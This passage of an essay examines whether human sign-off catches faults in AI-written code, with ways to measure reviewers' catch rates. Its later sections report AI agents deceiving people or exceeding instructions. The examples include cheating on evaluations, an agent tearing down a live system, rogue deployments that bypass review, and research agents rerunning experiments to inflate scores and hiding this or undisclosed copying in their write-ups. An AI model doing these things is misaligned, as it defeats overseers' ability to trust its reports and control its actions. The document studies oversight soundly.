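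Green also argues that such rules can make matters worse, because they legitimise systems that nobody should use. An agency that would not let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person nominally has the last word. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change a sentence, and the worries about its errors remain if it can.

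The same thing can happen in software. Suppose a team's tests miss 100 faults a year and its reviewers catch 40 of them, so 60 reach customers. The team then relaxes its tests because "someone reviews everything", and 200 faults reach the reviewers. If they still catch 40%, 120 faults reach customers, which is more than the 100 that would have reached them with the original tests and no reviewers.

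There are good reasons not to apply Green's pessimism directly to code. Much of his evidence concerns predictions about people. A judge cannot check at the time of the decision whether a defendant would be arrested again, but a code reviewer can run the program or check the database for two customers with the same number. Review design also makes a large difference. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the share who found the logged password from 3% to 46%.

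Green says that how good human oversight could become is an open empirical question. He mentions promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A team could try this by hiding the AI reviewer's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded their own.

Green wants to keep people in these decisions, but he wants agencies to assume that human oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments could start with members of the public, who are quicker and cheaper to recruit, and then move on to the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight after adoption.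 None of the policies he reviewed required a test of this kind before adoption.

Low-stakes software, such as a shop's address form, doesn't need a public vote. A manager who presents human approval as a safeguard should still be able to say what share of faults reviewers catch, and planting known faults in the review queue is one way to measure this. Green points out that even perfect oversight would not justify an algorithm that violates people's rights when it works as intended.

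### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several high-profile accidents and argues that when an automated system fails, people can wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in an automated system the human takes the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by EPIC). A newspaper column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

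Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies that made the system more responsible because they chose to deploy it.

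A named sign-off can have the same effect. If the shop's faulty cache shows customers each other's addresses, the log will contain the name of the reviewer who approved it, but probably not the names of the manager who gave that reviewer two hours to review 40 requests or the person who let both stores number their customers from 1.

An approver who had the authority, skill, information and time to find a fault, but approved the change without looking, is responsible for much of the resulting harm. If the company withheld any of these, the people who designed the review share the responsibility. Responsibility is easier to settle if the team records the approver's name, what they saw, how long they had and who set the threshold.

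### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, several outlets reported that Amazon had begun to require senior sign-off on AI-assisted code. Its retail website had just had four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email, reported by the *Financial Times*, in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned new safeguards. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

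Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but the reference had been removed from the later one.

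Other reports describe a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before release. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* calls the measure temporary. The broader rule is compatible with Amazon's denial because it covers every change to a critical system, whether or not AI was involved. There is reasonable evidence that Amazon tightened its reviews, but the senior sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes remains disputed.

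Such a rule would have had mixed effects anyway. Senior engineers have competence and authority, but they are few and often busy. As agents write more of the code, nearly every change will be "AI-assisted", and senior engineers could be approving changes they have no time to read. If Amazon's account is right, a rule limited to AI-written code also would not have covered the March incident, in which the AI only gave advice.

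Amazon has twice attributed an incident to "user error". In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system, which took a cost-tracking service offline in mainland China, according to Last Week in AWS. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls — not AI", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. That may well be correct, since an agent with narrower permissions might have been unable to do the damage. But it doesn't explain why Amazon's systems let an agent have such broad permissions. In its statement about the March incident, Amazon went further and said that its own systems allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

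### Making the contributor answer for the code

Open-source projects can't order anyone to review more, so some require more of the people who submit code. LLVM, which makes widely used tools for building compilers, adopted an AI policy after nuisance contributions rose during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to review it. They are always the author, are "fully accountable" for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. They must also label contributions that contain a lot of generated material.

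The LLVM policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. The project has made one exception, for a bot that maintains certain build files. The policy also forbids using AI to fix problems set aside for beginners, since those are meant to teach people the code.

Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a change than its maintainers spend on reviewing it. According to the policy, nobody can weigh these factors objectively, so the judgment is left to maintainers. They can label a change that fails this test "extractive", ask for a justification and, if the contributor doesn't improve the change, have the discussion locked. The policy cites a pull request that came with a proof from a checking tool as an example of a valuable contribution.

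The policy would be hard to enforce against a contributor who lies about having read the code. But it makes someone responsible before the review starts, and a maintainer can test the contributor's understanding by asking a question.

Many popular projects have no AI policy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

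Rahman's paper surveys 239 practitioners, apparently the same people as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. When asked an open question about how their reviewing had changed, 119 said they ask for a stated rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner before they review. That is about 60% of the 200 who gave a usable answer, or half of all respondents. One wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge."

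The 60% figure combines several demands. When people chose from a list of conditions for starting a review, 57% chose a clear description of the change, 42% chose evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32% chose an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code.

Respondents often wanted an explanation even when the code passed its tests. For a change that reorganised code without changing its behaviour, 52% were likely to accept a person's version without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI's. The difference may be exaggerated because the question about people always came first and the wording of the AI question emphasised explanation more.

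Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change looks finished but lacks a rationale, adequate checks or an owner. A fluent description used to suggest that the author had done this work, but an agent can now write one in seconds. Respondents therefore gave more weight to how a newcomer behaved during the review. A professional response to initial feedback was highly influential for 82% of them, while an active GitHub profile was highly influential for only 23%.

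## How to measure whether a sign-off catches faults

A reviewer with authority, skill, information and time may still miss most of the faults in a change. The catch rate, the share of the faults present that a review finds, would show whether this happens, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many faults a real change contained. An organisation can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers find, or by having two people review the same code separately and comparing what they found. Most teams use figures their software already collects, which take less work to obtain but can be badly misleading.

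### Figures that teams already have

A refusal rate means little unless someone knows how many changes deserved refusal, and setting a target for the rate makes it even less informative. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) discusses a rule that treats a low number of defects per page as a sign of a poor inspection. The paper warns that this rule tempts inspectors to find just enough defects to pass, whatever the quality of the document.

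Time spent per changed line can expose the worst reviews, since nobody reads 400 lines in 20 seconds, but a longer time is much weaker evidence of a good review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the available checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these faults, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, so a keystroke log would have made the successful reviews look less active.

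A shorter review isn't necessarily worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Confidence is a poor guide too. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed the fault in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Sixteen people caught one fault and missed another, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher for the fault they caught.

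Many teams count the comments that led to a change, which shows that a review had some effect but not that it found the faults that matter. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Two other reviewers each found about a third of the defects, although their shares of useful comments differed by 17 percentage points. A person who leaves sensible comments about naming and structure could catch equally few defects.

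Faults found after release are real, but counting them does not give the catch rate, which also depends on how many faults reviewers caught. Suppose two teams each find ten faults after release, and their reviewers missed no others. If reviewers on one team had caught 90 faults and those on the other had caught two, their catch rates were 90% and 17%. Counts of faults found after release are also incomplete. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of 97,347 changes merged into the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced new bugs. The true share is higher, because some bugs never come to light and others are never traced to the change that caused them.

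### The airport precedent

Many airports test their baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it. If not, staff examine the bag further.

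Airports do this partly because real threats are rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also raise fewer false alarms in that case, which suggests that they become less willing to report a target.

The best evidence on whether the scores predict how well screeners find real items comes from a study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in 1,184 covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

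However, screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that someone who catches 90% of planted threats would catch 90% of real ones. Scores on planted threats are better for comparing people or following a trend.

The airport evidence supports planted threat images more as a way to measure screeners' performance than as a way to improve it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that they could improve performance, because frequent feedback improves motivation. The average score at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but training, experience, staff selection or familiarity with repeated images could explain the rise.

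### Planting faults in a review queue

The planted faults should resemble those that agents introduce and reviewers miss. The best source is the team's own history. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) traced bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later. A team that plants only the kinds of fault its reviewers have caught will probably overestimate its catch rate.

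Someone else should check that each planted fault is really a fault. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their Django patches, they found that 8 of the 60 labelled wrong were acceptable and 3 of the 30 labelled correct were faulty. If reviewers find 9 of 20 planted faults but 3 of the other 11 are harmless, the catch rate is 9 out of 17, or 53%, instead of 45%.

A coordinator then puts the fault into a change that looks like ordinary work, with the usual kind of author, description and tests. The release software keeps a private list of planted changes and blocks them from being merged, whatever the reviewer decides. The fault must also do no damage when the automated tests run it. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoided this risk by changing only the text of a permission prompt, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. For a trained model, the coordinator could submit a candidate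 whose training data includes some of the test records, and block its deployment in the same way.

Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not where. Some of the coordinator's changes should contain no fault, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise score 100%. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents, used 30 pull requests, five of them correct, in separate copies of open-source projects. A test for each defect's presence was written before the pull request was opened.

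Deciding in advance what counts as a find matters for human reviewers too. Rejecting a change because of a badly named variable should count as a miss, since the agent will rename the variable and resubmit the fault. A question such as "why does this apply at exactly $50?" should count as a find if the answer would expose the fault. Other real faults that reviewers notice are worth fixing but shouldn't be counted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) follows this rule in testing an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted in copies of research papers.

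Soon after each review, the coordinator tells the reviewer about the planted fault and shows them what they missed. If the fault was in a real change, someone must review that change again without it. Buser's paper notes that screeners who only ever see threats in planted images may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted in it. A code reviewer could likewise dismiss a real fault after learning that it was not planted.

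Feedback may help reviewers catch faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of faults participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results halfway through, although practice could also explain the rise. Alertness may fade quickly, though. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, but spacing planted faults well apart is still sensible, so that the score reflects how reviewers perform on an ordinary day.

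### From a count to a catch rate

Suppose reviewers find 9 of 20 planted faults. The estimated catch rate is 45%, but with so few faults, chance could have shifted it a lot. The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66%, using Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples.

The team can use this rate to estimate how many real faults there are. If reviewers found 27 real faults in the last 2,000 changes, and those were 45% of the total, there were about 60, or 30 in every 1,000 changes. Reviewers would catch 13 or 14 of those 30 and miss 16 or 17.

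The next table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the team plants more faults. It treats the 30 faults per 1,000 changes as known, though in practice that number is uncertain too.

| Planted faults | Found | 95% interval for the catch rate | Faults getting through, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 26% to 66% | 10 to 22 |
| 40 | 18 | 31% to 60% | 12 to 21 |
| 100 | 45 | 36% to 55% | 14 to 19 |
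| 400 | 180 | 40% to 50% | 15 to 18 |

Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many faults. A team that makes 200 changes a week and plants faults in 2.9% of them, the rate at Buser's airport, would plant about six a week and reach 100 in four months.

Twenty faults are enough to show that reviewers don't catch 90%, which may be all a manager needs to know, but too few to show whether a new checklist helped. If reviewers found 9 of 20 before the checklist and 13 of 20 after it, a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the checklist had no effect.

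One overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Suppose the 9 faults found were 8 of the 10 visible in the changed lines and 1 of the 10 that depend on code elsewhere. If nine-tenths of real faults depend on code elsewhere, reviewers will catch about 17% of all real faults and miss 25 of the 30.

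### An estimate from two independent reviewers

A team can also estimate its catch rate without planting faults. Suppose two people review the same changes without seeing each other's comments. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of those faults are found by both.

The first reviewer found 12 faults, including 6 of the 10 that the second reviewer found, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, there were 20 in total. The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' counts and divides by the number of faults both found: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so they missed about 4, and their combined catch rate is 80%.

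Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked. The formula fails if the overlap is zero, so a common correction adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result. Here the corrected estimate is 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose the changes also contain 20 faults that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because neither knows that both stores number their customers from 1. The reviewers' counts stay the same, so the formula still gives a total of 20. But there are now 40 faults and the pair missed 24 of them, so their catch rate is 40%.

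In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 48 situations 1,000 times each and found that the corrected formula generally underestimated the number of faults. When the reviewers found hardly any faults in common, the typical estimate could be more than 90% too low. Using the formula to decide whether code needed another review was still better than passing everything. Briand and colleagues used data from real inspections of requirements documents and found that estimates from fewer than four inspectors were rather inaccurate and often too low.

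Sharing comments makes the estimate even lower. If the second reviewer only confirmed 10 of the first reviewer's 12 faults and found no others, the formula would give 12 × 10 / 10 = 12, as if nothing had been missed. Two reviewers who have read the same AI review are not independent either. False alarms raise the estimate because they increase one reviewer's count without adding to the overlap, so someone must first confirm that each reported fault is real.

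### Cost, trust and realism

If a planted fault takes an hour to write and check and half an hour to review, 20 of them take 30 hours. That may be too much work for a shop's address form, but it is modest for a team that handles payments and has never checked whether its reviews work. The two-reviewer method is a good place to start because it adds only a second review and also finds real faults.

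Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, particularly if a low score affects their pay. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. But Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 80% if the results have consequences for individuals, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images. Few code reviewers will see that many planted faults. Even if everyone on a team has the same true catch rate of 45%, about one in ten will find two or fewer out of ten planted faults, and another one in ten will find seven or more. It is fairer to announce the programme beforehand and report only the team's score.

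Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small, as they estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats without such images, instead of 11.7%.

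The effect could be larger in code, because agents may make mistakes that a colleague would not think to plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents are likely to produce errors that don't resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to people. Planting faults taken from agents' own past changes reduces this problem, but a team should still assume that it catches real faults somewhat less often than planted ones.

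### What a sign-off record should contain

A catch rate describes a team's reviews in general, but if a particular change goes wrong, an auditor needs to know what its reviewer examined. A sign-off that records only a name and a date doesn't show that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for documenting human oversight, including the information overseers receive, the rules they follow and the reasons for their decisions. The paper applies the template to a hiring system and notes that responsibility could be left with neither of the two people assigned to oversee it.

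A useful record for the shop's faster account page might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version approved | Identifier of the final commit; any later edit cancels the approval |
| People | Requested by Tom, written by an agent, approved by Priya, who could refuse it |
| What had to stay true | Customers see only their own accounts; corrected addresses appear immediately |
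| Evidence supplied | All tests passed; the agent wrote the new ones; Priya read the AI review after her own |
| What she examined | All 45 lines of code; three callers; 28,800 look-ups replayed on both versions |
| What she did not examine | Behaviour when memory runs out |
| Faults found | Shared customer number and outdated addresses; both fixed and the replay repeated |
| Remaining doubts | Memory use at busy times; Tom will monitor it for a week |
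| Time | Received at 9:10, approved at 15:40, with four other reviews that day |

The entry for what the reviewer did not examine is easy to leave out, but without it an auditor can't tell whether she knowingly accepted a risk or never thought of it. For a trained model, the record should also identify the training data and test set, and include how many candidates the agent tried and who set the threshold and why.

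Software should fill in the version, the times and the test results, because people make mistakes and may be tempted to tidy up the record afterwards. The reviewer should write the entries about what they examined, since an agent could produce a convincing account of a review that never happened. A reviewer can also record a check they didn't do properly, so the record should include the commands and results of any comparison so that an auditor can rerun it.

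Reviews of changes with planted faults also leave records, and the auditor can check these against what the changes contained. If a reviewer signed off on such a change and wrote "checked all callers", but any one of the callers would have revealed the fault, the auditor has reason to doubt the same words in that reviewer's other records.

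## Human sign-off where AI systems build AI systems

A fault in the shop's account cache harms customers until someone corrects it. A fault in code that trains, tests or monitors an AI model can also distort the evidence for later approvals, because that code produces the scores and logs that approvers read. AI companies now have their own models write much of this code. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as not yet achieved and not inevitable, but possible sooner than most institutions are ready for.

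### Faults in the code that measures

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two carefully maintained public rankings of AI agents. In one test, agents handle requests from airline customers. On tasks that used the airline's database, a grading error put a general-purpose agent 13 points below one built for the test, which made generality appear to reduce accuracy. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, so about half of its attempts went ungraded and the software stored them as failures. When Liu graded those attempts by the test's own rule, without rerunning any agent, the gap closed.

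Liu found other errors. A cost column counted some model calls twice, and some records listed actions as the agent's when the grading program had written them. A check misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. Each fault produced a plausible number. Outsiders could find the errors because the data were public, whereas data from a company's internal tests usually are not.

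The same kind of error could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a company will release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 1.5% of safety tests, and the model's true rate is 2%. If the grading program skips half the attempts at random and the software stores them as harmless, the reported rate will be about 1% and the model will pass. A larger test would give the same wrong rate with a narrower margin of error. OpenAI warned in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

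Liu proposes some easy checks. One is to report what share of the attempts the program graded, which would have exposed the airline error immediately. Another is to fix the version of the grading program and publish what changes when a new version regrades old attempts. Monitoring needs a similar check, because an empty log can mean either that the model did nothing wrong or that the monitor has stopped recording. A team can send a harmless test event through the monitor every day and confirm that it appears in the log.

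Faults in training code can also have effects that outlast their correction. Suppose an agent writes the program that scores a model's answers during training, and the program gives full marks for code that passes only because the model weakened the tests. The model may learn to weaken tests. Correcting the program later won't change that model, and if the model has meanwhile written tests for its successor, those need checking as well. A sign-off record for training code should therefore list which models the code trained. Anthropic describes a related possibility, that rare misaligned behaviour in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". It does not claim to have observed this.

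### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. The share depends on what counts as code. In May, according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into production, while the company's leaders publicly estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. The lower figure was conservative, because the company's software missed some of Claude's lines and people had not written all of the remaining lines by hand. None of these figures measures how much of the code engineers read.

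Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures who directed the work, so "supervision" could mean anything from rerunning each experiment to reading a summary at the end.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, explains where the number comes from. As of September, AI completed 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests were "fully autonomous", meaning people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% of pull requests make up the reported figure.

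The 88% would therefore include a developer who types "try again" three times and merges the result unread, while one who writes a single careful request and reads the diff closely would fall within the 12%. If both percentages describe the same set of changes, AI completed about 79% of them with at least three rounds of human instruction, but this doesn't show that anyone read the code.

News reports can blur the difference between approval and review. Google described its AI-generated code as "approved by engineers", but The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* described it as "reviewed by human developers".

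It is unclear how much all this speeds up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of the whole research process, and that some parts were becoming automated "but humans remain involved". In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, using the term broadly for AI that helps scientists build its successors, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if automation has improved some stages without yet speeding up the whole process.

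Kavukcuoglu has also said that agents control part of DeepMind's computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents choose the experiments and manage the budget, and that the lab has not disclosed the size of their share. Whoever grants such a budget approves the experiments before they are chosen, so that approval can't replace a review of the results.

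### Review inside Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have more code to check. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a substantial gain, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. The result also comes from a live service, where serious bugs tend to be noticed. A bug in a training or testing program may never cause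 an incident, so a review of past incidents would miss it.

As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. That trend could also result from staff checking the code less carefully. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. A session with a fault that neither the user nor the judge noticed would therefore have counted as a success.

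Anthropic reports that many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as readable as a person's, though not all agree. One employee described good days when everything is automated, and other days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's remark, but it fits Spinellis's warning that a reviewer can approve working code without understanding it.

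### What outside assessors found

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. Such a deployment could bypass human sign-off, which can only stop work that somebody submits for review. The executive summary gives no figure for how much of the agents' work people reviewed at any of the companies.

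METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents did significant engineering work at the companies. They were strongest on work where progress was easy to check, such as making a program faster, and much weaker on work that needed strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to finish. Some apparent successes on METR's longest tasks turned out to be cheating.

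Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed this claim and found that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An approver can also be right by luck, so a good outcome doesn't show that the evidence was adequate.

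Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

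This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic's securities filing said the company "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has probably met it already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Whoever signs off on whether the threshold has been met has to rely on an estimate whose plausible range includes values on both sides of it.

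Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping competitors. In the earlier four-company study, any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR is open about these limits and had unusually good access, but a reader who accepts its conclusions is in much the same position as an approver who sees a test score but not the test.

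### A research result that shrank on inspection

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that shows what can happen when people check an agent's research. Epoch asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training that would beat a strong existing method. For comparison, Epoch used SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip.

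Both models reported improvements. The researchers then reviewed the transcripts and found that both had repeated nearly identical training runs when progress stalled, and had benefited from the variation between them. Picking the best of several such runs makes the method look better than it is, as with the best of the shop's 20 candidate models. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

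Fable 5's technique had no benefit once the researchers excluded gains from reruns. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when the researchers compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's work that fell within the task. That part seems to have come from existing methods, which the write-up barely acknowledged.

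A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, later got the highest score on the task. The SDPO paper was probably in its training data, and the model built its method from a partial copy of SDPO without disclosing the copying. The researchers noticed that it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO".

Reading the final code alone would not have exposed the reruns, because a diff doesn't show how many times the agent ran its method. Anyone approving automated research needs a list of every run, including the failures, and how long each took. It also helps if someone else repeats the winning run and the baseline the same number of times. The experiment covers one task and a handful of models, so it doesn't show how often such reports mislead. Owen and Bye also leave open how far the behaviour was deliberate, although the transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores.

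A real gain in an experiment may not carry over to the models a company sells. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the 97% figure alone would not have justified approving the method for those models.

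### How Google's engineers checked AlphaEvolve's programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write programs and repeatedly improve the ones that score best. The AI CUDA Engineer, which searched in much the same way, exploited its own test program. DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve describes checks beyond the score.

One program was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Engineers preferred it to a neural network because people could read and debug it. They tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used. After release, they measured its effect on the real machines, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Another program sped up part of a language model's arithmetic. Software compared its output with the original's on random inputs throughout the search,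 and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

These checks were feasible because the finished programs were short and the right answer was known. The faster arithmetic had to give the same results as the slower version, but nobody had a correct answer to compare with Sol's new training technique. Experts also had to confirm only the finalists. Google has since built AlphaEvolve into a prototype called Computational Discovery, which generates and scores thousands of pieces of code, too many for a person to check each one as closely (Google Research, *A New Era of Discovery*, 2026).

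### Whether approval at the end is enough

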